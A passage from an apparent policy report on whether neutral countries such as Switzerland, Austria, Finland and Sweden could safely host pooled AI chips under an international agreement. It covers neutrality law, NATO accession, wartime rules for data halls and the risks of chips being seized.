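Swiss voters voted on 27 September 2026 on the neutrality initiative, which was proposed by the group Pro Suisse and members of the People's Party. It would have defined Swiss neutrality in the constitution as perpetual and armed, and banned sanctions on warring states unless the United Nations had adopted them. Switzerland could have cooperated with a military alliance only if it was under attack or an attack on it was being prepared.

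Supporters of tighter neutrality argued that Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, above all since 2022, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026). The Citizen's *Swiss to vote on whether to tighten neutrality* (2026) reported that the Kremlin also backed the campaign, which probably hurt it. The government replied that an army cannot improvise cooperation once a war has begun. Plüss warned that other European countries might stop buying Swiss defence equipment altogether if they doubted Switzerland as a partner.

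About 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected the initiative, on a turnout of around 47 percent, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Cassis said this was "not a vote against neutrality", which seems fair. Even the upper house of parliament, which opposed the initiative, had wanted to put permanent and armed neutrality into the constitution, as long as the government stayed free to impose sanctions. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters endorsed neutrality as the government had practised it since the invasion of Ukraine, and that many also distrusted the motives of the initiative's backers.

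The initiative's supporters objected to that practice, and the vote does not resolve Russia's complaint. Foreign governments will judge for themselves whether Swiss neutrality is credible, whatever the Swiss decide it requires of them. The September vote showed that most Swiss voters are content to let ministers weigh each war on its merits. That will reassure Britain or Germany, but not a government that expects to be the next target of European sanctions.

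Two months later, on 29 November, 54.3 percent of voters approved the looser arms export rules. The new rules cover 36 partner states, mostly European but including the United States, Japan and Argentina. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026), Parliament had passed the law with 25 countries in mind, and the government added Iceland and ten EU members in May.

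| | Before the revision | Revised War Materiel Act |
|---|---|---|
| New Swiss arms for a partner state at war | Forbidden | Allowed if the state does not use them in that war and neutrality law permits it |
| Passing Swiss arms on to another country | Needs Swiss consent | Often free, though Switzerland can still insist on its consent |
| Swiss arms for Ukraine | Forbidden, directly or through other countries | Forbidden, directly or through other countries |

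The last row, from Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026), means that Switzerland would probably still refuse Germany's request for the Gepard rounds. The left-wing parties that forced the referendum found this perverse, complaining that the law gave the United States and others a "total free pass" but still denied weapons to a country under attack, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on exporting war materiel*. Daniel Jositsch, a Social Democrat in the upper house, went further and said that Switzerland was no longer neutral under the new rules.

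Supporters were thinking mainly of the arms industry. *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) reports the government's view that the reform would strengthen the industry and therefore the country's own defence. This is a serious argument, because a permanently neutral state has no allies to defend it and so needs an army, and a small country can't sustain an arms industry on its own army's orders. Sweden had the same difficulty during the Cold War, when its neutrality depended on Western military technology.

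The revision matters for neutrality because it turns some refusals required by law into decisions for ministers. In March 2026 the War Materiel Act required them to refuse new licences for the United States. Under the revised act, Washington could ask for arms during a war and promise not to use them in it. Neutrality law would still apply, but refusing would be the ministers' choice. The government may now also depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Parmelin, who was president by then, welcomed the return of "room for manoeuvre", but this discretion also gives a stronger state a reason to put pressure on the government.

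Nobody yet knows how strictly the government will use these powers, and Bernet (2026), in *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport*, notes that the practical details are still open. The first test will come when a partner state at war asks for a licence that the old act would have ruled out.

### Austria's exception in the constitution

Austria faces the same conflict between sanctions and neutrality, but it addressed the conflict in its constitution when it joined the EU in 1995. Its parliament added an article, now numbered 23j, that allows Austria to take part in the EU's foreign and security policy, including decisions to cut economic relations with other countries. The article has the same rank as the neutrality law of 1955, and Austrian lawyers generally treat it as an exception to that law. The core of the 1955 law, including its bans on alliances and foreign bases, still applies.

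Austria's arrangement is clearer and more predictable than Switzerland's. Its constitution allows it to join EU sanctions, and EU law requires it to apply them once they are in force. Chinese owners of chips in Vienna would therefore depend on EU decisions. Austria can veto sanctions, because EU governments adopt them unanimously, but it has been more willing to use that power to protect its businesses than its neutrality. In December 2023 it held up a package of sanctions on Russia until Ukraine suspended Raiffeisen, a large Austrian bank still operating in Russia, from a list of companies it accused of sponsoring the war.

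In February 2022 the EU decided to pay for arms for Ukraine from a common fund, the European Peace Facility. Austria abstained under a rule that lets a government stand aside without blocking the others, and paid only toward non-lethal supplies such as fuel and protective equipment. This keeps Austria from financing a belligerent's weapons, which matters legally. The practical effect is small, because when Austria pays more toward non-lethal supplies, other members can spend more of their own money on weapons.

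Austria's neutrality is less clear-cut when it comes to military transit. The country lies between Germany and Italy and borders several of the EU's eastern members. It has let other EU countries' military transports cross its territory, and some may have carried equipment that ended up in Ukraine. The Hague ban on moving munitions across neutral territory applies only to belligerents. Germany and Italy are not belligerents, so Austria can argue that letting their convoys through complies with the letter of the rule. Russia could reasonably reply that the munitions reach the front regardless of who transports them.

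Air defence has caused a similar dispute. In July 2023 Austria and Switzerland signed a declaration of intent to join the European Sky Shield Initiative, a German-led scheme for buying air-defence systems together. Both attached a statement reserving their neutrality. Their governments describe the scheme as joint purchasing and say that each country will decide for itself when to fire. In Austria the far-right Freedom Party, which won the most votes in the 2024 election but did not get into government, calls it a breach of neutrality and also opposes the sanctions. The critics' strongest argument is that missile defence works better when neighbours share radar data, so a country that buys the same equipment as NATO members will be under steady pressure to connect it to theirs.

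In 2025 the Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that neutrality alone did not protect the country and that she was open to a public debate about joining NATO. She acknowledged that there was no majority for joining, and one is unlikely to emerge soon given how attached Austrians are to neutrality. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, warned in response that Austria would become a target for Russian military planners if it joined. The threat makes sense only if Moscow still distinguishes between a neutral country that applies EU sanctions and a NATO member.

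## Why Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland and Sweden gave up non-alignment while Switzerland and Austria were still working out how far neutrality let them punish Russia. Both applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, 83 days after the invasion of Ukraine began. Some scholars think the invasion shocked them into applying, and others think they were completing a move toward the West that had begun 30 years earlier. The answer matters to an owner of pooled chips because a gradual shift gives more warning than a sudden one.

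### Thirty years of moving closer

Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, after the Soviet Union's collapse left them free to do so. Finnish leaders presented membership largely as a remedy for a severe recession, but Arter (2022) argues in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* that their main motive, which they did not state publicly, was security. The word "neutrality" no longer suited a country that had joined a common European foreign policy. Finnish officials first spoke of keeping the "core of neutrality" and soon settled on "military non-alignment and a credible national defence". Sweden had kept its non-alignment in 1992 but begun to describe neutrality in a nearby war as only a possibility.

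In 1994 both countries joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of exercises and training for non-members. Swedish forces later served in NATO-led operations in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya. In 2009 Sweden declared that it would not remain passive if another EU or Nordic country was attacked, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality in a Baltic war. In 2021 Finland decided to buy 64 American F-35 fighters. According to the University of Helsinki (2023), this choice confirmed Finland's military compatibility with NATO and its willingness to work closely with the alliance's members.

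Finnish governments also said that they might join one day. A government report of 1995 ruled out new defence arrangements for the time being but promised to reconsider if Finland's surroundings changed. Later governments called this the "option" to apply. In 2013 President Sauli Niinistö compared the policy to sitting on a fence, which he thought was quite a good place to be. Some Finns came to see the option as a deterrent, since Russia would want to avoid pushing Finland into the alliance. But *Four rounds of the Finnish NATO debate* (Forsberg, 2023) points out that nobody had settled which Russian action would show that the deterrent had failed.

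Sweden's parties came to support NATO membership at different times. According to ICDS (2022), an Estonian research centre, the Liberals endorsed it in 1999, the centre-right Moderates in 2003, and the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party in 2015. The Social Democrats, who were in government when Russia invaded Ukraine, still opposed membership at that point.

*Sweden's quest for shelter* (Thorhallsson and Stude Vidal, 2024) argues from this history that the Swedish decision was neither very surprising nor radical. The argument works less well for Finland, where decades of cooperation hardly changed public opinion. Finnish support for joining never rose above 30 percent between the end of the Cold War and 2022, according to *Finland and Sweden's Move to NATO* (Forsberg, 2022). Close cooperation may even have delayed membership by making it seem unnecessary. *Sweden, Finland, and the Meaning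 of Alliance Membership* (2023) argues that membership was also delayed because both countries had come to think of themselves as non-members.

### From the Russian demand to the applications

In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO stop admitting new members. For Finland, this put in doubt whether it could still choose to join. In May 2022 a reporter asked Finnish President Sauli Niinistö how President Putin would react to an application. Niinistö's answer to Putin was "You caused this. Look in the mirror". He explained that Finland and Sweden had stayed out of NATO by choice, and that Russia was now denying them that choice.

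The demand alone changed few minds. On 19 January 2022 the Finnish prime minister, Sanna Marin, called an application "very unlikely" during her term. In February Erkki Tuomioja, a former foreign minister, published a pamphlet arguing that Finland should have the option to join but should not use it yet. He later supported the application.

Finnish opinion shifted within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The polling firm Taloustutkimus questioned nearly 1,400 Finns for the public broadcaster Yle between 23 and 25 February, and for the first time a majority wanted to join NATO, according to The Nomad Today. BRINK's *Finland's Support for NATO Soars* reports that support kept rising in Yle's later polls. *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022), from the Finnish business think tank EVA, found a similar level of support in a separate survey for March.

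| Poll | Country | In favour of joining NATO |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022, cited by Forsberg | Finland | 28% |
| 23–25 February, Taloustutkimus for Yle | Finland | 53% |
| March, Yle | Finland | 62% |
| March, EVA | Finland | 60% |
| May, Yle | Finland | 76% |
| March, cited by Forsberg | Sweden | 47% |
| April, cited by Forsberg | Sweden | 53% |

Experts had expected Swedish voters to change their minds about NATO first, then Swedish leaders, then Finnish leaders, and Finnish voters last. Forsberg observes in *Bottom-up foreign policy* (2024) that the order was the reverse. He adds that Finnish opposition to NATO had been widespread but shallow, and that Russia's unprovoked attack on Ukraine reminded Finns of the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. He doubts that opinion would have shifted so far if Russia had not demanded an end to NATO enlargement, or had launched only a limited operation.

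Swedish leaders resisted longer. In early March the prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, said an application would destabilise the region. By 30 March she no longer ruled one out, as The Local's *Sweden's PM* (2022) reported. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Sweden’s long and winding road to NATO*, the government considered relying on the EU, staying non-aligned with a stronger army, or making a defence pact with Finland, with or without American guarantees. The defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, had promised his party's congress the previous November that he would never take part in an application, but on 11 April he accepted that membership was the only reasonable choice.

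### The reasons the governments gave

The Finnish Government's *Government report on changes in the security environment* (2022), sent to parliament on 13 April, made no formal recommendation, but its assessment left few alternatives to joining NATO. Ministers wrote that Finland faced no immediate military threat but would struggle to stay out of a war around the Baltic. Neither the EU nor a pact with Sweden could replace NATO, and the United States had given no explicit guarantees to European countries outside the alliance. Membership would make an attack on Finland much riskier for Russia and would cost 1 to 1.5 percent of the defence budget each year. It would also double NATO's land border with Russia and might provoke Russian interference while the application was pending.

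A working group of all the parties in Sweden's parliament, led by Foreign Minister Ann Linde, finished its report on 13 May 2022. The report, the Swedish Government's *Deterioration of the security environment* (2022), makes the case for joining NATO mainly by comparing members with non-members. Russia had never attacked a NATO country but had recently attacked countries outside the alliance, and nobody had promised to defend Sweden. If Finland joined alone, Sweden would be the only Nordic or Baltic country without such a promise, and Russia might see little risk in seizing the island of Gotland early in a war.

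Sweden's parties disagreed about whether non-alignment had ever worked. The Left Party argued that it had kept Sweden out of wars and let the country decide for itself in this kind of crisis. Members of the Liberals and Christian Democrats replied that Russia had never believed in it, which left Sweden in a "no-man's land" without the trust a neutral country needs or the protection an ally gets. Sweden's secret Cold War preparations with the West partly support this argument. But Russia had also said that it wanted Sweden to stay out of alliances, so it evidently saw some value in the policy even though it did not fully believe it.

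On 15 May 2022 the Finnish government proposed applying to join NATO, and the Swedish Social Democrats dropped their opposition to membership. Two days later the Finnish parliament backed the application by 188 votes to 8, according to DW's *Finland approves NATO membership application* (2022). A few Finnish opponents complained that the process was rushed and wanted a referendum, but neither country held one. The Finnish parliament approved accession by 184 votes to 7 on 1 March 2023. Three weeks later the Swedish parliament did the same by 269 to 37, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swedish lawmakers endorse joining NATO* (2023).

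### What Turkey and Hungary got

Every NATO member has to approve a new member, and Turkey and Hungary used this to delay both countries' accession. Turkey accused Finland and Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants. In a memorandum signed in Madrid in June 2022, the two countries promised not to support the main Kurdish militia in Syria, to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and to have no arms embargo on Turkey. Sweden also amended its constitution so that it could pass a tougher law against taking part in terrorist organisations.

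On 30 March 2023, all 276 lawmakers present in Turkey's parliament voted to approve Finland's entry into NATO, according to Michigan Public's *Turkey's parliament clears the way for Finland to join NATO* (2023). Hungary had approved it a few days earlier, and Finland became a member on 4 April.

Sweden waited another 11 months, during which it promised to support closer ties between Turkey and the EU. Turkey ratified in January 2024, and the American government then cleared a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey worth about $23 billion. In February, three days before the Hungarian parliament voted, Sweden agreed to sell Hungary four Gripen fighters. Sweden joined on 7 March 2024.

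Turkey obtained changes in Swedish policy and law without threatening Sweden, because Sweden needed Turkey's approval to join NATO. A chip host that applied to join such an alliance would likewise need the approval of every member, including any that owned chips in the host country or wanted chips owned by others. The host might make its largest concessions while it was still formally non-aligned.

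### After accession

Both countries ended their non-alignment in practice as well as formally. In December 2023 they signed defence agreements that gave American forces access to 17 military sites in Sweden and 15 in Finland, and both parliaments approved the agreements the following summer. Sweden agreed in 2024 to lead a NATO land force in northern Finland, and NATO opened a headquarters for land operations in the Finnish town of Mikkeli in 2025. Finland's withdrawal from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect in January 2026.

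Russia has mostly responded without military force. In the autumn of 2023, about 1,300 asylum seekers arrived at the Finnish border from Russia without visas. Finland accused Russia of sending them and closed the land crossings. Russia re-established its Leningrad Military District in 2024 and began expanding bases near Finland, though it had sent most of the ground troops stationed there to Ukraine. Sweden's military intelligence service judged that the country's security had worsened in 2025 and that the Russian threat could grow until 2030, according to Odessa Journal's *Sweden warns security situation worsened in 2025, Russian threat growing*.

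Supporters of non-alignment can point to these developments as the rise in tension they predicted. But Russia's war in Ukraine would have worsened relations anyway, and the Swedish service gives the war as the main reason they worsened. Nobody can know how Russia would have treated the two countries if they had stayed out of NATO.

### Why Austria, Ireland and Switzerland stayed out

Other European neutrals did not apply to join NATO, which suggests that neither a long drift away from neutrality nor the shock of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is enough on its own to end neutrality. In 1996 the Finnish diplomat Max Jakobson predicted that Finland, Sweden and Austria would all eventually join NATO. Finland and Sweden have joined, but Austria has not.

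| | Joined the EU | Joined the Partnership for Peace | Land border with Russia | Basis of neutrality or non-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1995 | 1994 | About 1,300 km | Government policy |
| Sweden | 1995 | 1994 | None | Government policy |
| Austria | 1995 | 1995 | None | Constitutional law |
| Ireland | 1973 | 1999 | None | Government policy |
| Switzerland | Not a member | 1996 | None | International recognition and the constitution |

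Austria moved away from neutrality in the 1990s in almost the same way as Finland and Sweden but stayed out of NATO, so this gradual shift cannot by itself explain why the other two joined. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is not a sufficient explanation either, since all five countries condemned it and applied sanctions.

Legal differences may help explain why Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO while Austria and Switzerland did not. Finland and Sweden could apply on a decision by their leaders. Austria would need a two-thirds majority in parliament to change its neutrality law, and Switzerland could join only if most voters and most cantons agreed. But Irish neutrality is also mainly government policy, and Ireland did not apply.

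Geography better separates Finland and Sweden from Austria, Switzerland and Ireland, which stayed out of NATO. Finland borders Russia, and Sweden faces it across the Baltic. To reach Austria or Switzerland by land, a Russian army would have to fight through NATO countries, and Ireland lies beyond Britain. These three countries get much of the alliance's benefit without joining. Finns also remembered the Soviet invasion of 1939, and Sweden had to consider what would happen if Finland joined alone.

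The shock therefore seems to explain why Finland and Sweden applied in 2022, and their exposure to Russia explains why they did so and the other neutrals did not. Drift explains how they could apply so fast, because their armed forces could already work with NATO's. It also explains more of Sweden's decision than Finland's, since four of the eight parties in Sweden's parliament favoured membership before the war, compared with only two in Finland's.

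Austria and Switzerland look like safer hosts by this test, but only because Russia was the threat. A war between the United States and China might expose them in other ways, such as through their dependence on trade with both.

### How much warning a chip owner would have had

Elected governments in Finland and Sweden ended several decades of non-alignment, with large majorities in parliament and without breaking a treaty. Nobody had invaded either country, so an army or demolition charges would not have prevented the change. If either had been hosting pooled chips, NATO membership would not have required it to seize them. But a rival of the United States would have had its hardware on the territory of an American ally, and later near bases open to American troops.

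Ministers' assurances would have been a poor guide to whether Finland and Sweden would apply to join NATO, and their decisions to arm Ukraine a better one. Hultqvist changed his mind about five months after his promise, and Marin called an application "very unlikely" four months before Finland applied. On 28 February, four days after the invasion, the Finnish government agreed to send Ukraine weapons. Sweden's parliament did the same at about that time, the first time it had agreed to arm a country at war since the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939. Such deliveries by a state breach neutrality law, so a chip owner watching for breaches would have had about 11 weeks' notice of the applications.

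Finland joined NATO about ten and a half months after applying, and Sweden after nearly 22 months. That might have been long enough to build a data hall elsewhere and move the pooled chips there, if the host allowed it. Russia would have had much less time to move its chips, because both countries were already applying EU sanctions in the first days of the war.

A chip agreement could give owners the right to remove their chips as soon as the host applied to join an alliance, and could require the host to wait a fixed period before joining. The right of removal is probably more useful. Finnish and Swedish officials worried most about the period between applying to NATO and being protected by it, and Britain promised both countries help on 11 May 2022 partly to cover that period. A host that felt similarly threatened would have a strong reason to break its promise to wait.

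## Whether warring states may use computers in a neutral country

Even if a host stayed out of every alliance, the owners of its chips could go to war with each other. The host would then have to decide quickly whether to let their chips keep running. The Hague rules of 1907 do not mention computers, but they probably allow a neutral country to keep civilian work going for both sides and forbid it to let either side use the chips to fight. The host's main difficulty would be telling civilian work from military work.

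### What the 1907 rules cover

Article 8 of the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, written with telegraphs in mind, does not require a neutral country to stop warring states from using its telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment. Article 7 does not require it to stop private exports to them either. If the neutral country restricts either activity, Article 9 requires it to apply the restrictions equally to both sides. It must also make private owners of communications equipment treat both sides equally. Taken alone, these three articles would let a cloud company in a neutral country rent computers to both armies.

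Article 3 is stricter about equipment that belligerents install themselves. They may not set up a station on neutral soil to communicate with their forces, or use one they set up there before the war if it serves purely military purposes and has never been open for public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral country to stop both. If a foreign government equipped a data hall in peacetime, closed it to the public and handed it to its army, the hall would look much like a military station built before the war, though Article 3 covers only communications equipment.

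It would therefore matter who owned the chips and who ran the data hall. Article 8 covers equipment belonging to the neutral state, to companies or to private individuals, so it fits chips owned by an American company better than chips owned by the American government. Article 7 protects only private trade, and a host government that ran the hall under a treaty could hardly call its service private trade. A companion convention on naval war bans supplies from the neutral state itself "in any manner, directly or indirectly", and *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) applies that ban to land war as well.

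### Like a cable or like a weapon

If AI computing resembles a public cable, the host only has to offer both sides equal access. Official statements by Italy and the Netherlands apply this rule to computer systems in general, saying that a neutral state may not deny access to one side while allowing it to the other. According to Tang, the legal scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt extend the comparison even to malware. They argue that an attacker cannot fully control the route its code takes, and that a neutral country can seldom identify the harmful packets passing through its networks.

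Neither reason applies well to a data hall. The owner chooses which hall to send work to, and the host can count the machines doing it. A cable also delivers a message unchanged, whereas an AI system might turn a week of drone footage into a list of targets.

Tang thinks whether something counts as "war material" should depend on its effect on the war, so the term can include software, intelligence and AI tools that guide drones or analyse battlefield data. The best evidence for this view is a First World War case in which a Swiss military court found that two colonels had breached neutrality by regularly passing the army's daily intelligence briefing to Germany and its allies, even though the advantage might have been "only formal and external". Tang also cites French and British contraband lists from 1939–40, which included maps and documents. These are weaker evidence because a contraband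 list sets out what a belligerent may seize at sea, and private traders in neutral countries could lawfully ship such goods at their own risk.

An effects test could cover a lot, since electricity and weather forecasts also help armies. Tang limits it to things with a tangible effect on the fighting. Van De Velde (2022), in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict*, instead compares data transfers to telegrams and data-processing tools to munitions. Pooled chips would mostly process data, so under this comparison they would be closer to munitions.

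Most governments that have taken a position distinguish communication from fighting. Austria's 2024 position paper accepts that a belligerent's data may pass through a neutral country, but says that belligerents may not carry out war-related cyber activities from installations there. Switzerland's foreign ministry took a similar view in 2021. Under the Czech position, the broadest of the three, a neutral may not let a belligerent use any computing infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, apart from open networks such as the internet. A cyberattack launched from the hall would clearly be unlawful under all three. Using the hall to choose targets or sort intercepted messages would break the Czech rule, but whether it would break the Austrian and Swiss rules is more open to argument, because they were written with cyber operations in mind.

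The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) turns the Hague principles into rules for computer networks. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual's central term is "belligerent rights", meaning roughly what only a state at war may do to its enemy.

- Rule 150 forbids belligerents to direct such acts by cyber means against computers in a neutral country.
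- Rule 151 forbids them to carry out such acts by cyber means in neutral territory.
- Rule 152 forbids the neutral state to allow this knowingly.
- Rule 153 lets the injured side take the steps needed to counter the misuse if the neutral fails to end it.

The Manual counts civilian equipment on neutral soil as neutral even if a belligerent owns it, so the outbreak of war alone would not make the chips enemy property open to attack. But the Manual is not binding, and Antonopoulos (2022), in *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, notes that the few military manuals that cover cyber warfare do not generally follow it. Cordey and Kohler (2021), in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, found no publicly known case of a state applying neutrality law to a cyber operation. They also reported that China and Russia disputed whether the laws of war, which include neutrality law, apply in cyberspace.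 An agreement that put Chinese chips in a neutral country would therefore need its own rule for wartime.

Satellites complicate this only a little. Neutrality law is based on territory, and *The Application of the Traditional Concept of Neutrality* argues that it does not apply to objects in outer space. A host country would therefore not have to police a satellite that relayed computing work to the data hall, but it would still be responsible for the hall itself.

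### States A and B

Suppose States A and B each keep 50,000 H100-equivalents in the host country, and war breaks out between them. A is using its chips to find targets in drone footage, while B is forecasting harvests and screening possible medicines. The host can leave both sets of chips on, switch both off, or stop only the military work.

| Host's choice | If computing is like a cable | If computing is like arms |
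|---|---|---|
| Leave both on | Lawful, because access is equal | Unlawful, because the host is helping A fight |
| Stop both | Lawful, because the restriction is equal | Lawful |
| Stop only military work | Lawful if the same rule binds B | Lawful if the host enforces it |

Leaving everything on is the easiest choice but also the riskiest. B would protest, and might move its own military work to the hall. The host would then be treating A and B equally, but if computing counts as war material, it would be breaking the law twice, since it may not supply either side. Having signed the contracts in peacetime would not be a safe defence, because Tang argues that continuing to supply a country after it goes to war can breach neutrality even under a contract signed before the war, although Switzerland let earlier arms licences continue in 2026.

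Stopping both sides is lawful on either reading and doesn't require the host to judge what either is doing. It could still hurt one side more than the other. If A has plenty of computing at home and B does not, A could move its targeting work home, attack, and rely on the host to switch off B's chips. The host might reduce the harm by letting both sides keep running hospital systems and similar services. The German jurist Michael Bothe, whom Tang quotes, holds that impartiality allows different treatment if the difference is justified.

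Stopping only military work fits the law best. A would complain that the rule was aimed at it, since only its chips would be shut off, so the host should announce the rule before any war begins. In the autumn of 2025, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to cloud services that the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. This shows that an operator can cut off one military customer while still serving others. But Microsoft was restricting its own service, whereas a host government would be shutting off machines that belong to a great power.

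A might also argue that it was the victim and deserved help. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro think states may arm a country defending itself against an unjust attack. Tang replies that states disagree about who the victim is in all but a few clear cases, and that states must stay neutral unless the UN Charter or a recognised legal exception applies. Tang's rule is much safer for a chip host, because A and B would each call the other the aggressor.

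Even if a checking centre ran no military work, its reports to B about A's military computing would start to look like intelligence once A and B were at war. The US Navy's legal handbook, as Tang quotes it, treats giving a belligerent any information about its enemy's forces or operations as a breach of neutral duties. The centre might have to suspend its reports when both sides most wanted them, unless A and B had agreed in advance that reporting could continue.

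### Who can tell what a workload is for

The operator of a data hall can see how much power the chips draw, how long a job runs and how much data goes in and out. These measurements might help distinguish training a model from using one, but they do not reveal what the job is for. The same translation model can translate medical records or intercepted phone calls, and the same image model can count cattle or tanks. If A encrypts its data, the host cannot read it either.

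Neutral countries faced this problem with telegrams. Early in the First World War, after Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable, Sweden passed on German diplomatic messages under a layer of Swedish code. Britain noticed, protested and slowed down all Swedish traffic. In 1916 President Wilson let the German embassy send messages in German code over an American cable. The United States thus unknowingly helped to carry the Zimmermann telegram of January 1917, which offered Mexico support in recovering territory from the United States. Switzerland was more careful. Its censors allowed international telegrams only in a national language or English, and banned ciphers for everyone except the government and foreign embassies, as Cordey and Kohler recount.

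A chip host could copy the Swiss rule and stop any wartime job that its inspectors cannot read. A would have to show the host its code and data or do without the chips. The rule would not settle every case, because inspectors can confirm that a program recognises vehicles without learning who will receive the results. Inspections would also be hard to arrange if B's inspectors worked in the same building. A would rather move its military work home than let them see it, which would suit the host.

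Van De Velde suggests that a neutral government could review each request for data or services and stop or delay any that would favour one side. The number of requests might make that impractical for a whole country's cloud industry, but a hall with a handful of government customers would be much easier to supervise.

The umpire would have to rule quickly. In 2026 Switzerland took two weeks to rule on the first American overflights. In that time, 50,000 H100s could provide 16.8 million chip-hours, enough at the speeds assumed earlier for about 60 training runs at the proposed limit of 10^24 operations each. To keep such runs from going ahead before a ruling, a host could pause all unexplained work when fighting starts and let each owner apply to resume.

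### What the host has to prevent

A neutral state does not have to know everything that happens on its computers. Costa Rica says that a neutral must not knowingly allow belligerents to use them for hostile purposes, and that how much it must do depends on the means reasonably available to it. Austria rejects constant monitoring as excessive and a danger to human rights, but would hold a neutral responsible for activities it "should have become aware" of. The Dutch government expects more, including constant vigilance and a permanent scanning capability.

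These limits exist mainly to protect countries that cannot see what crosses their networks. They would do little to protect a country hosting chips, because an agreement worth signing would give it inspectors, registers and a count of every machine. With better monitoring, the host would have fewer excuses if it failed to detect a military job.

The law lets a neutral resist a breach even by force, so the host may certainly cut the power to A's chips. Under Article 24 of the naval convention, if a warship overstays in a neutral port, the neutral may disable it for the rest of the war and detain the crew. By analogy, the host could keep A's chips switched off until peace without confiscating them.

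### When B could lawfully attack the hall

B would have to show that the hall had become a military objective and that the host had failed to stop A from using it. According to Just Security, the usual test for a military objective is that the hall makes an effective contribution to military action and that damaging it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Processing intelligence or running a targeting system would easily meet the first condition. A contract between A's army and the operator would not be enough, nor would A's having trained a military model there before the war. Under the prevailing view, B must presume the hall is civilian when in doubt.

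If B acted in the host's country, it would also have to respect neutral territory. Under Rule 153, it could act there only if the host had failed to end the misuse, and any use of force would have to comply with the UN Charter. In practice, B should first complain and give the host a chance to switch off the chips. Van De Velde notes that for a slight breach, many lawyers would allow only non-military responses, such as a claim for compensation. Most think a neutral country becomes a party to the war only if its breaches are serious and systematic.

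If B is losing soldiers to A's drones, it may not wait long before attacking the computers A uses in the neutral country. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armies' reliance on cloud computing could draw attacks into neutral countries far from the fighting. B might also mistakenly bomb a computer hall that A had never used for war.

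How the host housed the chips would affect what B could lawfully destroy. If one building serves both military and civilian customers, the United States and Israel regard all of it as a target and do not weigh the loss of its civilian parts separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss against the military gain. Keeping A's and B's chips in separate buildings would protect B's civilian work from a strike on A's chips. It would also make the strike easier for B to justify, and B would no longer have to destroy its own chips to reach A's.

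## How pressure over AI chips differs from pressure over ore, gold or territory

Great powers have pressed neutral countries for iron ore, gold, railway lines and airfields. AI chips resemble each of these in some way, but whoever seized a working data hall could start using it sooner than a mine, and a few guards could ruin it more easily. Whether these differences help or hurt the host depends mainly on who wants the chips and for how long.

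### Four things a neutral can hold

| | Iron ore | Gold | Land | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main value | Supply over years | Buying power | Position | Computing while they run |
| Delay before use | Months, if fighting wrecks the railway or port | Days, if a buyer accepts it | Hours or days | Hours in a working hall, months from storage |
| Outside needs | Coal, trains, miners | A willing buyer | A garrison | Electricity, cooling, spare parts, engineers, software |
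| Ageing | None | None | Slow, as weapons change | A few years |
| Destruction | Possible at railways and ports | Very hard | Possible for tunnels and runways | Easy |
| Removal | Slow and bulky | Easy | Impossible | Fairly easy |

Germany needed Swedish ore every year, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the people who mined and shipped it. A great power might need a chip hall only once, if a single training run could produce the AI system it wanted. It could seize the hall, finish the run and have no further need for the host's cooperation. This is probably the biggest disadvantage of chips for a host, because the host would then have no steady trade to withhold.

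Chips are also much easier to carry away than ore. An H100 server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes with their servers. That is about 80 truckloads, or 16 flights by a cargo aircraft carrying 100 tonnes. A crew that unplugged and packed 1,000 servers a day would finish in about two weeks. This would help an owner move the chips out before a war, but it would also help a thief who had an empty data centre with about 150 megawatts of electricity to run them.

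Whoever seizes AI chips may not need to move them. A company in Shanghai or Seattle can run a job on a machine in Zurich without any shipment crossing a border. A host under pressure could hand over a password, which is harder to notice than a convoy of 80 trucks.

The ageing of AI chips mostly helps a neutral host, because other states have less reason to pressure it over outdated chips. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* that chips become outdated as new generations arrive every few years. But a chip becomes outdated only by comparison with newer ones. If an agreement stopped the production of newer chips while researchers kept finding better training methods, the old chips could become more valuable each year, because the same chips could train more capable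 models.

### A training run in 29 days

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. Suppose a training run gets 40 percent of that. A hall of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

It would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and would pass the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours. Using the faster 8-bit format at half of peak speed would cut the 29 days to about 12.

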